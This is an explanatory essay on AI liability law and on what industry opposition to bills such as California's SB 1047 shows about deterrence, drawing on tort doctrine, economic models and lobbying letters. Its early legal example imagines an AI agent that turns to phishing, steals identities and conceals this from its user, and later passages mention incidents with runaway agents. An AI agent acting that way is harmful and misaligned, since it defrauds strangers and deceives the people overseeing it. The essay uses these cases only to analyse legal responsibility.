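# What AI Industry Opposition to Liability Rules Shows About Whether Liability Would Deter

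## Liability rules and the argument from lobbying

A liability rule determines when a company must pay for harm its product or conduct caused. In recent years lawmakers in the United States and Europe have proposed several such rules for artificial intelligence, and AI developers, their investors and their trade associations have fought many of them. The best-known fight was over SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Some supporters of liability treat the opposition as evidence that liability would deter, reasoning that companies would not bother to fight a rule that made no difference to them. Critics answer that companies fight laws for many reasons, most of which reveal little about whether a law would make AI safer.

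### How an injured person gets compensation

Most claims for compensation fall under tort law, the largely judge-made law on wrongs that injure other people. In an ordinary case, the injured person has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and how large the loss was.

Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives an example that works for most of the rules at issue. A user tells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to start a profitable internet business. The agent chooses phishing. It sends fraudulent emails, steals strangers' identities and conceals this so well that even a careful user would notice nothing. The strangers lose money even though the user did nothing wrong.

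Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. This is already the general rule in California (section 1714 of the Civil Code), and the state's Senate Judiciary Committee cited it as existing law in its analysis of SB 1047. The victims would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have stopped the agent. Weil, a law professor, thinks they may not be able to.

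Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it took care. The rule traditionally covers unusual and dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, the owner pays, however good the cage was. Under this rule, the phishing agent's victims would need to show only that the agent caused their loss. SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, is narrower. The developer would pay if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it.

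Product liability, the part of tort law that deals with defective goods, is less strict than its reputation suggests. Dean Ball, a policy writer, notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that an influential guide for American judges changed the test for defective designs in 1998. Courts that follow it weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which brings the test closer to negligence.

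A statute can give injured people a private right of action, which lets them sue under it themselves, or it can leave enforcement to a public official who seeks civil penalties. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that followed SB 1047, takes the second approach. According to the California Senate press release on the bill, the Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties, and it creates no new liability for harm. If the phishing agent's developer had broken SB 53's reporting duties, the state could seek a penalty, but the victims would still have to rely on ordinary tort law. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that the penalties are limited to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

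### Why economists expect liability to deter

The phishing victims are not the developer's customers, so they can't take their business to a competitor as a dissatisfied user could. The developer collects the revenue while other people bear the losses, an externality that gives it too little reason to spend money on preventing them. Liability shifts the losses back to the company, which is usually in the best position to reduce them.

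In a hypothetical example, the agent defrauds strangers of $10 million a year and earns its developer $5 million. Monitoring would cost $2 million a year and prevent $6 million of the fraud. With no liability, the developer has no financial reason to buy it. Under strict liability, if every victim sues and wins, monitoring saves the developer $6 million in damages and costs $2 million. But the developer would still owe $4 million for the remaining fraud and have only $3 million in earnings after paying for monitoring, so it does best to withdraw the agent. Under negligence, if courts would regard a lack of monitoring as careless, the developer buys the monitoring, owes nothing for the remaining fraud and keeps selling the agent.

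A liability rule can therefore deter in two ways, by making a company act more carefully and by making it do less of the risky activity. Negligence mostly affects how carefully the company acts. Weil gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects that in AI cases, courts would similarly check whether a developer used established safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all.

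The company considers its expected liability cost, which is the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount it would pay. This can be far below the harm. Suppose that, under the same strict rule, only one phishing victim in five recovers anything. Monitoring now saves $1.2 million in damages and still costs $2 million, so the developer does not monitor. For very large harms, a company can also be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, covers Weil's proposed remedy of letting people sue over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic", while the company still exists to be sued.

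### The argument in two steps

According to the argument from lobbying, companies oppose a liability rule because they expect it to cost them money, and a rule that costs them money will make them more careful. If both premises are true, opposition is a sign that the rule would deter.

No full statement of both steps has turned up in print, though supporters of liability have published each one separately. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to stating the first. The four professors backed SB 1047 and were answering investors who had dismissed the risks it addressed as science fiction. If that were so, they wrote, "companies should have no issue with being held accountable" for mitigating them. Because the companies did object, a reader could infer that they expected to pay for something. Even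 on that reading, the professors were arguing that the risks were real, not that the lobbying proved liability would work.

The second step has more advocates. Gary Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, hoped that companies that realised they could be liable would consider the consequences of their actions more carefully, even if nobody ever paid a penalty under the bill. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument, suspected that companies liable for crimes and scams their models assist would "work quite hard" to prevent them. Both rely on the ordinary economic case for liability rather than on evidence from lobbying.

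The critics divide in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz supported the bill, but his *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* (2024) gives reasons to doubt the first step. He observed that OpenAI's four-page letter against the bill named no specific provision that would do harm, and he thought most of those campaigning against it would have opposed any bill. If so, their opposition reveals little about what this bill would have cost them. After SB 1047 failed, Ball saw considerably broader negligence bills advancing in many states without the same outcry, and with support from some of the industry. If expected liability drove the opposition to SB 1047, the broader bills should have drawn more opposition.

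Ball is sceptical of the second step, at least for catastrophes. He accepts that liability is a major problem for AI developers, but argues that it "only weakly incentivizes" them to guard against extreme risks, because managers tend to put losses of that size out of their minds. In the comments at Hyperdimensional, he pointed to a wide empirical literature that casts doubt on whether tort liability produces precautions at all. A commenter replied that markets always fall short of theory and that price signals such as liability are still among the better tools available, but conceded that he too had some doubt about negligence and extreme risks. Another reader mentioned oil tanker companies, which often put each ship into its own corporation so that there is nobody worth suing. Liability plausibly caused that change in conduct, but the change does not make the tankers safer.

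Schwarcz and Wolff reach a similar conclusion by looking at insurance. More liability would lead AI companies to buy more cover, and insurers would then decide which safeguards to demand. This worked badly in cybersecurity, where insurers assessed clients with questionnaires and set most premiums by revenue or sector, so a company that spent more on security often paid no less. Insurers also brought lawyers in early after an incident to shield information from later lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI liability to produce similar problems, including "symbolic safeguards". Their objection is strongest where an insurer covers the damages, since a developer rich enough to go without insurance still pays for harm caused by its own carelessness.

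Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, worries that liability could discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that few outsiders can study, because plaintiffs can use what a developer learns about a danger against it in court. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* goes further and proposes that lawmakers consider liability shields, which free a company from liability on stated conditions, to encourage investment in chatbots that respond better to users in distress.

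The second step is the weaker of the two. In the version of the example where one phishing victim in five recovers money, the rule costs the invented developer about $2 million a year. The developer therefore has good reason to lobby against the rule, even though the rule does not change the developer's conduct.

### Other reasons to oppose a liability rule

Companies may also oppose liability for reasons other than having to pay for real harm. They may fear nuisance suits, which are unlikely to succeed but which a defendant may pay to end. Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, expects that allowing claims over AI output will bring many more of them, "sound or not". Companies may fear for their reputation, since a lawsuit can put internal emails and grieving families in the news even when the company wins. They may object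 to the cost and delay of compliance. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* called the bill's requirements expensive and time-consuming. They may dislike legal uncertainty, and Fortune (2024) reported that opponents found SB 1047's language too vague. Or they may simply dislike regulation, as Mowshowitz concluded about much of the campaign.

Most of these are also costs, so the first step can still hold if "cost" means any cost. But nuisance suits that are equally likely against careful and careless developers give neither a reason to take more care. A cost encourages care only if taking more care reduces it, and opposition alone does not show which kind of cost a company has in mind.

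### Who the opponents are

Developers are the companies a court would order to pay, so their positions are the most informative about expected liability. They disagreed over SB 1047. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after lawmakers adopted its suggestions.

A judgment against a developer can wipe out its investors' stake but will not normally reach their other assets. But firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, both of which opposed the bill, back many startups that build on other companies' models. If liability made developers slower to release models, or less willing to give them away, these investors would lose money even if no one sued them. Their opposition could reflect a belief that the rule would change developers' conduct in ways they dislike.

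Letters signed by trade associations are the weakest evidence of what any one developer expects to pay, because the associations pay no damages themselves. They speak for members with mixed interests, including many that will never train a large model, and members pay them partly to object to bills. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, two technology industry groups, signed the veto request in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* alongside think tanks such as R Street itself.

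### Where liability stands in late 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on liability for AI harm, so most claims rest on existing law. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence by showing what was wrong with a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while norms of reasonable practice are still forming. Calo thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Ramakrishnan would make the plaintiff's task easier. When a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, he would let the case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness, which would directly help the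 phishing victims.

Courts have begun to let suits against AI developers proceed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability and wrongful death claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide (ABA Journal, *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*). OpenAI faces about a dozen suits alleging wrongful death, mental distress and similar harms. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits, in the same week as five private complaints (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other groups against five leading developers after a series of incidents with runaway agents, seeks a court order but no damages.

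Those incidents have also revived interest in legislation. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports growing support for strict liability, the strictest option. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. The European Union dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, but a separate directive on defective products, which covers commercial AI software, applies from December 2026.

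Negligence law already applies to AI companies, so a company's stake in fighting a new liability rule is only the difference between that rule and existing law. For SB 1047 that difference may have been small. Ramakrishnan told Marcus in 2024 that the bill's liability provisions mostly clarified what was probably already the law but was not yet widely known.

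## How to work out what a company's opposition shows

To judge whether a liability rule would make a company more careful, a reader has to split the company's expected loss into parts and ask which parts more care would reduce.

### Five parts of the cost

Compared with existing law, a new rule changes a company's expected yearly cost by

M + N + R + K − B

M is what the company expects to pay on well-founded claims. N is the cost of defending and settling weak suits. R is damage to its reputation. K is the cost of compliance and delay, including any safety work the company does because of the rule. B is any advantage the rule gives the company over its rivals.

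Opposition shows only that the managers think this sum is positive. Two developers might each expect to lose $50 million a year. For the first, M is $40 million and K is $10 million. For the second, M is only $2 million and K is $48 million, from weak suits, bad publicity and paperwork. Both have the same reason to write to the legislature, and their letters may look alike.

Deterrence depends on how far M falls when the company takes more care, rather than on M's size. A developer can face a large M that safety work barely reduces, or end up with a small M under a rule that did change its behavior. In the negligence version of the phishing example, the developer bought $2 million of monitoring and then owed nothing for the remaining fraud, so its M was zero and its K was $2 million. It could truthfully complain that the rule was all compliance cost, even though the rule had made it more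 careful. Care can also reduce R, since fewer accidents mean fewer embarrassing trials, but M is the part that lawmakers mean to tie to harm.

B can be large enough to make a company support a rule. In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) modelled an industry in which regulation raises every firm's costs and drives out the least productive firms, leaving more of the market to the survivors. In the model, large firms can gain when regulation mainly raises fixed costs, which do not depend on how much a firm sells. When it raises only the cost of each unit sold, no firm lobbies for it. To test the model, they used a ChatGPT data analysis tool to classify more than 30,000 American lobbying reports as supporting or opposing stricter rules. Larger firms were more likely to support stricter rules, especially in concentrated industries. Firms with heavy debts or a lot of fixed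 capital tended to oppose them.

Writing a safety plan is close to a fixed cost for a frontier developer, while damages tend to grow with use of the product. If the model applies to AI, a large developer has more reason to support a reporting law than a liability rule, so its support for a reporting law is weak evidence of how it views a liability rule.

### Why a costly rule can leave safety unchanged

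The judgment-proof company is the clearest case of a large M that does not deter. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), the standard analysis, considers someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He treats a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one, because he loses everything either way.

Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A company with assets y, smaller than L, can lose only y. If it considers only its average outcome, it minimises x + p(x)y. It therefore spends too little on care, and the fewer assets it has, the less it spends. In Shavell's model, a company with few enough assets takes no care.

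An example shows what this means for lobbying. Suppose an AI system has a 0.2% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and safety work costing $60 million a year would halve that chance. Under strict liability, if the company must pay for all the harm, its expected damages are $200 million a year without the work and $100 million with it. The work saves $100 million a year and costs $60 million, so the company does it.

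Now suppose the company can pay only $20 billion. Its expected liability is $40 million a year without the work and $20 million with it. The work costs $60 million and would save only $20 million, so the company does not do it. But the company still faces $40 million a year in expected liability, which is reason enough to lobby against the rule even though the rule does not make it any safer.

Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence, where proper care removes the liability instead of only making a payout less likely. If courts in the example treated the $60 million of safety work as reasonable care and never misjudged who had done it, a company that can pay $40 billion would behave differently under negligence than under strict liability.

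| The company can pay | Strict liability: does the safety work? | Strict liability: yearly cost to the company | Negligence: does the safety work? | Negligence: yearly cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | No | $40 million | No | $40 million |
| $40 billion | No | $80 million | Yes | $60 million |
| $100 billion | Yes | $160 million | Yes | $60 million |

The $40 billion company loses more under strict liability, so it has more reason to fight that rule. Yet only a negligence rule gets it to do the safety work. Judging deterrence by the strength of the company's opposition would therefore wrongly suggest that strict liability deters more.

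The table also complicates B. Under strict liability, the richest company loses $160 million a year, while a rival that can pay only $20 billion loses $40 million. The richest company may also object because the rule puts it at a disadvantage to that rival.

This example has two limits. The $20 billion company would pay in full for a $1 billion accident, so it has the normal incentive to prevent one. The $40 million a year is also still a reason not to run the system at all. Shavell's illustration is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Its limited assets weaken its incentive to refrain from building the plant, as well as its incentive to build it safely.

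Lawmakers can correct for this by requiring insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the idea to frontier AI, explains that premiums bring the expected loss forward and spread it over time. A judgment-proof company will not buy this cover by choice. At a fair price, insurance for the full $100 billion would cost the $20 billion company $200 million a year, and four-fifths of that would pay for losses it would not otherwise bear. If the law required the cover, and the insurer could check the safety work and price it correctly, the work would cut the premium by $100 million, so the company would do it. If the insurer could not check, compulsory full cover would, in Shavell's model, leave the company with no reason to take care. The record of cybersecurity insurers that Schwarcz and Wolff described suggests that this is a practical risk.

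### What a choice reveals about beliefs

Inferring a company's expected costs from its lobbying resembles revealed preference, in which economists work out what people value from what they choose. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in the strict form of the theory, choice comes first and a preference is only a formal description of it. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against attempts to revive this view. One of the two most common objections to the view that Beck discusses is the argument from belief, which holds that what people choose depends on what they believe as well as what they want.

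The objection applies to lobbying. A company may oppose a bill because its lawyers have misread it, or because it expects a harmless bill to open the way to a stricter one next year. *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000) argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, and that game theory shows especially clearly why they cannot do without people's unobservable states of mind. Lobbying is a game in this sense, because a company's best move depends on what it expects legislators, rivals and courts to do.

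The company's beliefs about courts are especially uncertain. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that judges and juries have awarded very different damages for similar harms, and questions how well such a system prices harm. If a company cared only about the average award, this variation would not change its response. But managers who dislike risk would pay extra to avoid erratic awards, so they would oppose a rule more strongly than M alone would justify. If juries also misjudge who was careless, taking care protects a company less, which makes the rule more frightening but a weaker deterrent.

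### What lobbying spending reveals

Readers can learn more from a company's lobbying spending than from a letter, because the spending puts a lower limit on what the company thinks is at stake. Suppose $1 million of lobbying raises the chance of defeating a bill by 5 percentage points. A company that spends the money for this purpose must value defeat at $20 million or more, since 5% of anything less is under $1 million. In general, if spending s raises the chance of defeat by q, the company's stake is at least s divided by q.

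Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, turned this reasoning into a method. She treated lobbying as a contest in which groups on both sides spend money to change the chance that a policy becomes law. Each group keeps spending until the change in probability from another dollar is worth only a dollar to it, so a researcher who can estimate how much spending changes the probability can work out what the policy is worth to the group. Kang applied the method to 538 energy policies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008. For a group lobbying alone, raising or lowering a policy's chances by 1.2 percentage points would cost at least $3 million. By the arithmetic above, a group willing to pay that must have at least $250 million at stake. She estimated that a policy was worth over $500 million to a group on average.

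In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015), a summary of the research, Kang valued the policies at over $400 billion in total to major oil companies, which spent $160 million on lobbying. A modest lobbying budget is therefore poor evidence that an AI developer has little to lose.

The calculation works only if the reader knows which policy the money went toward, and disclosure records make that hard to establish. The federal reports Kang used give a client's total spending but do not divide it by policy. She also found that legislators often move provisions between bills, so she tracked policies instead of bills. A developer that reports lobbying on an AI bill may have spent all the money on the bill's audit requirements and none on liability.

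The effect of each lobbying dollar also varies. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying on the 2009 American climate bill was significantly more effective when it came from firms that expected to lose money than from firms that expected to gain. If opponents of an AI bill have the same advantage, so that $1 million buys them 10 percentage points instead of 5, the minimum stake falls from $20 million to $10 million.

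A company that spends money opposing a bill may have other aims besides defeating it. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argued that companies spend on politics partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. Some of the spending against a California bill could therefore be aimed at officials in other states, and an estimate of the bill's cost to the company based on that spending would be too high. Campaign donations are even weaker evidence. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, found that giving rises with income and that, after suitable controls, donations have little relationship with how legislators vote, so some donations may not be an investment in policy.

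Companies can also influence policy without lobbying officials directly. Wolton distinguishes direct lobbying from outside lobbying, which applies pressure through the public, and argues that spending on direct lobbying is not an adequate measure of an interest group's influence. A developer that can publicly threaten to leave a state may need few lobbyists.

Share prices offer another way to estimate the total. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms* examined a federal law that tightened the rules on lobbying. Shares in the firms that lobbied most did worse than expected, by 0.7% over three days and 1.4% over 21 days. A researcher could measure the response to news about a liability bill in the same way, but only for companies with traded shares and only if the effect were large. For a company worth $1 trillion, a $1 billion loss is 0.1% of its value, which is too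 small to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes.

Even a perfect estimate from spending or share prices would give only the sum of the five parts. For example, the $20 billion company that ignores the rule and the $100 billion company that obeys it both have good reason to spend $1 million to defeat it.

### Silence and cheap talk

A company that dislikes a bill may still do nothing, because the bill's defeat benefits every developer, including those that did not pay for the campaign. Suppose five developers would each gain $15 million from defeat, and $1 million of lobbying would raise the chance of defeat by 5 percentage points. That lobbying is worth $3.75 million to the group but only $750,000 to each developer, so none will pay for it alone. *Public Choice and Tort Reform* finds this kind of collective action problem among manufacturers and insurers, and uses it to help explain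 why they did not stop American tort liability from expanding.

Trade associations let companies share the cost of lobbying. Macedoni and Weinberger cite earlier research which found that firms in highly competitive industries tend to lobby through associations, while firms in concentrated industries with distinct products are more likely to lobby alone. Frontier AI looks more like a concentrated industry with distinct products. If a leading developer leaves lobbying to its association, it may have little at stake, or it may be happy to let other members pay.

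Companies' public statements have a different weakness. Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Astroturf*, by Lyon and Maxwell, builds on Crawford and Sobel's standard 1982 theory of cheap talk. In its model, a policymaker wants to match the strictness of a policy to the seriousness of a problem, and a firm has reasons to manipulate what the policymaker learns. The policymaker knows this, so he has little reason to believe the firm's unsupported word. The firm may still get the policy it wants by influencing which other groups lobby, so a letter from small startups is not always independent of the large company that shares their position.

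A developer's warning that a bill will end AI research in California is almost no evidence of how much the bill would cost the company. A company facing $40 million a year in damages would give that warning, and so would one that merely disliked the paperwork. A company's statement that it welcomes accountability is just as weak if it supports no actual bill. An insurer's quote or an itemized estimate of what the required tests would cost is better evidence, because someone else can check it.

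### Lobbying in place of care

A company can respond to a liability rule with more lobbying instead of more care, and this may be cheaper.

In the worked example, the $100 billion company would lose $160 million a year under strict liability. If $1 million of lobbying lowers the chance of the rule by 5 percentage points, it saves the company an expected $8 million for every year the rule would have lasted. No safety work in the example comes close to that return, so the company would lobby first and do the safety work only if the rule passed anyway.

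A company that fails to block a rule may still lobby against its enforcement. In *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, Steel modelled a firm that first chooses how far to risk breaking the law and then, if investigated, how much to spend on making enforcement politically difficult for the regulator. He tested this on nearly two decades of US Securities and Exchange Commission cases and found that investigations led politically active firms to raise lobbying spending by about 32%. Gordon and Hafer found a similar pattern in inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants. Large political donors complied less than small ones, and the regulator monitored them less.

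Both studies concern public agencies, which depend on politicians for their budgets and powers. An injured person who sues under a private right of action doesn't depend on politicians in this way, so a company can't use political pressure to discourage her suit. A developer that relies on political influence should mind private suits more than enforcement by an attorney general, even if both would cost it the same in damages. But a developer that fears nuisance suits should also prefer enforcement by an attorney general, so that preference alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

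### How far opposition should move a reader

Bayes' rule can combine these considerations. The reader starts with odds on a hypothesis and multiplies them by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that liability binds, meaning the company expects it to cost enough to affect its decisions about safety or release. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the reader starts from even odds.

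Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that liability binds. Suppose also that a company would oppose the rule with 95% probability if liability binds, and with 80% probability if it does not, since companies have many other reasons to object. If the company opposes the rule, the odds that liability binds become 95 to 80, and the reader's estimate rises to about 54%.

When nearly every company objects to every rule, a company that does not oppose one provides stronger evidence than a company that does. The probability of a company not opposing the rule is 5% if liability binds and 20% if it does not, so its lack of opposition lowers the belief that liability binds from 50% to 20%. Silence is weaker evidence than open support because a quiet company may be free riding, relying on others to oppose the rule.

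More specific evidence can be much more informative than opposition alone. Suppose a company asks only for relief from liability for catastrophic harm and accepts the rest of the bill. A general dislike of regulation would not lead it to single out that provision. If the company would make this request with 40% probability when liability binds and 10% when it does not, the request raises the probability that liability binds from 50% to 80%.

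But the 10% may be too low. The company that can pay only $20 billion also faces $40 million a year in expected liability for a catastrophe, so it would like relief too, even though the rule doesn't change its safety work. A reader who thinks such companies are common might raise the 10% to 30%, and belief would then rise only to 57%. So the request is strong evidence only about a company that could pay for most of the harm in question.

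Opposition from five developers is little stronger as evidence than opposition from one, because developers share trade associations, law firms and talking points. If their decisions were independent evidence on whether liability binds across the industry, five likelihood ratios of 95 to 80 would raise belief from 50% to about 70%, but these shared influences make the actual increase smaller.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

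The most useful evidence is conduct that only one explanation of the company's opposition predicts. Some of this conduct appears while a bill is under debate, and some only after the bill passes or fails.

- The amendments a company asks for. A cap on damages for proven harm points to M. A rule making losing plaintiffs pay the defendant's legal costs points to N, secrecy for internal documents to R, and later deadlines or fewer reports to K.
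- Whether the company drops its opposition when lawmakers remove one provision and leave the others in place. This is better evidence than the request itself, which may be a bargaining position.
- Its reaction to a liability shield that requires real safety work. A company that accepts the offer expects liability to cost it more than the work. One that wants the shield without the conditions may just want to pay less.
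- Its position on compulsory insurance or minimum assets. If a developer accepts liability for catastrophes but fights any requirement to show that it could pay, it may be counting on being judgment-proof.
- How opposition varies with wealth. If fear of catastrophic damages drives it, companies with more to lose should fight harder. Startups with almost no assets that fight just as hard are probably worried about something else, such as compliance costs or losing access to larger companies' models.
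- What it tells investors and insurers. Misleading them can bring lawsuits or void a policy, so a loss estimate in a securities filing or an insurance application is more credible than one in a press release.
- What it does as the bill's chances change. Hiring safety staff or delaying a release when a bill looks likely to pass, and reversing course when it fails, would be direct evidence of deterrence. Moving risky products into a thinly funded subsidiary, much as the oil tanker companies did with their ships, would point to avoidance instead.
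- Where its money goes after a law passes. More spending on testing suggests that the rule deters, while more lobbying over enforcement suggests that the company has found a cheaper response.

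## Reading the objections to California's SB 1047

SB 1047 is a good case for these tests because its opponents put their reasons in writing and lawmakers changed the liability terms during the debate. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the legislature amended it at least nine times before passing it in August. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the last two amended versions to August 19 and 22. An objection that was accurate in July could be out of date by September, so readers have to check each letter against the version its author had seen.

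### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the 10^26-operation threshold.

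The bill was about "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of similar severity counted too.

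The bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm, which is the language of negligence. Each developer also had to write a safety and security protocol. A court deciding whether a developer had been careful would consider how good the protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of rivals with similarly powerful models. A separate, stricter clause banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause did not mention care, so a developer that tested thoroughly and still misjudged the risk could arguably have violated it.

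Only the Attorney General could sue over these duties. The civil penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those caps are $10 million and $30 million. The state could seek the penalty only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, but the harm did not have to be critical. If a developer skipped a required test and this led to a small theft, the state could have sought the full $10 million.

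The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and injunctions (court orders to do or stop something), and the bill put no limit on these. The bill also voided contracts that shifted liability onto customers, and it let courts look past corporate structures set up to escape liability, roughly like those the oil tanker companies used. But it did not require developers to carry insurance or hold minimum assets, so it did little about companies too poor to pay for a catastrophe.

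### What the amendments softened

The June version was tougher in several ways.

| | June 2024 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Yearly statement to the state | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no perjury clause |
| Civil penalties | Not tied to harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
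| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division, supervised by a board | Division removed, board kept, some powers moved to an existing agency |
| Outside audits | From 2028, with a certificate needed before release | From 2026, with a yearly report |
| Prices for access to models | Uniform and public | No rule |

Most of the changes that softened the bill came in August. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, described them as loosening legal liability, because the earlier version would have let the Attorney General sue for negligence before a catastrophe happened. That is accurate, but a developer whose carelessness had caused a disaster would have faced nearly the same legal consequences under the final version as under the June one. The amendments mainly reduced what the state could do before any harm occurred, so they cut K, the cost of compliance and delay, more than they cut M, the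 expected payments on well-founded claims.

### The investors' letters

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote the most detailed attack, on August 2, before the main amendments. One of its seven headings was that the bill "creates new civil liability", but the text under it was largely about compliance. The firm first listed expensive duties, such as cybersecurity, testing and audits, and then the lack of agreed measures of AI safety for auditors to use. Only the third item, the Attorney General's penalties and power to have a model shut down, was about what a developer might lose in court.

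In the rest of the letter, the firm argued that company officers would have to swear to risks nobody could estimate well. It said this rule would help big technology companies because they had lawyers on staff, while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. The firm also objected to vague definitions, the shutdown requirement, the treatment of open models (those that anyone may download and modify) and the burden on interstate commerce.

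Y Combinator made the most alarming claim, warning in a letter that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Wiener (2024) quoted the letter in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* and replied that perjury requires a knowing lie. Y Combinator also objected to the threshold of 10^26 operations, said that the shutdown and testing rules could amount to a ban on open models, and predicted that companies would leave the state. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter with Y Combinator, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Few of them could ever have owed a penalty, since the bill's coverage started at $100 million of computing, but they had a stake in whether larger companies kept releasing models for free.

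### The developers' letters

Meta came closest to admitting that liability would change what a company does. According to The Markup, it argued that developers would be less willing to release open models if they feared being held responsible for everything people did with them. Meta had built its AI strategy around an open model that people had downloaded more than 300 million times.

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, which could be a complaint about any part of the bill's cost. The Markup also mentions a lengthy letter from Microsoft but quotes none of its arguments, so there is no basis for inferring Microsoft's motive. It reports that all three companies said little about the bill's whistleblower protections.

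OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on August 21, after the amendments, and did not mention liability. It argued that weapons risks were a matter for federal agencies with the right expertise, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers would leave California. Wiener, like Mowshowitz, complained that OpenAI did not criticize a single provision (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) carried his reply). That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to having the Attorney General and a new state board enforce the safety protocols, though not to what the protocols would have to contain.

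In the first of its two letters, dated July 23, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but promised support if lawmakers made a list of changes. It wanted them to remove nearly all enforcement before harm occurred, drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, and let companies decide what went into their own protocols. In exchange, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a weak protocol had contributed to it, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that nobody would hold a laptop maker responsible for a terrorist's plans, because the maker can't prevent them, but that AI developers have a duty to take reasonable measures because an AI system can in principle learn to refuse.

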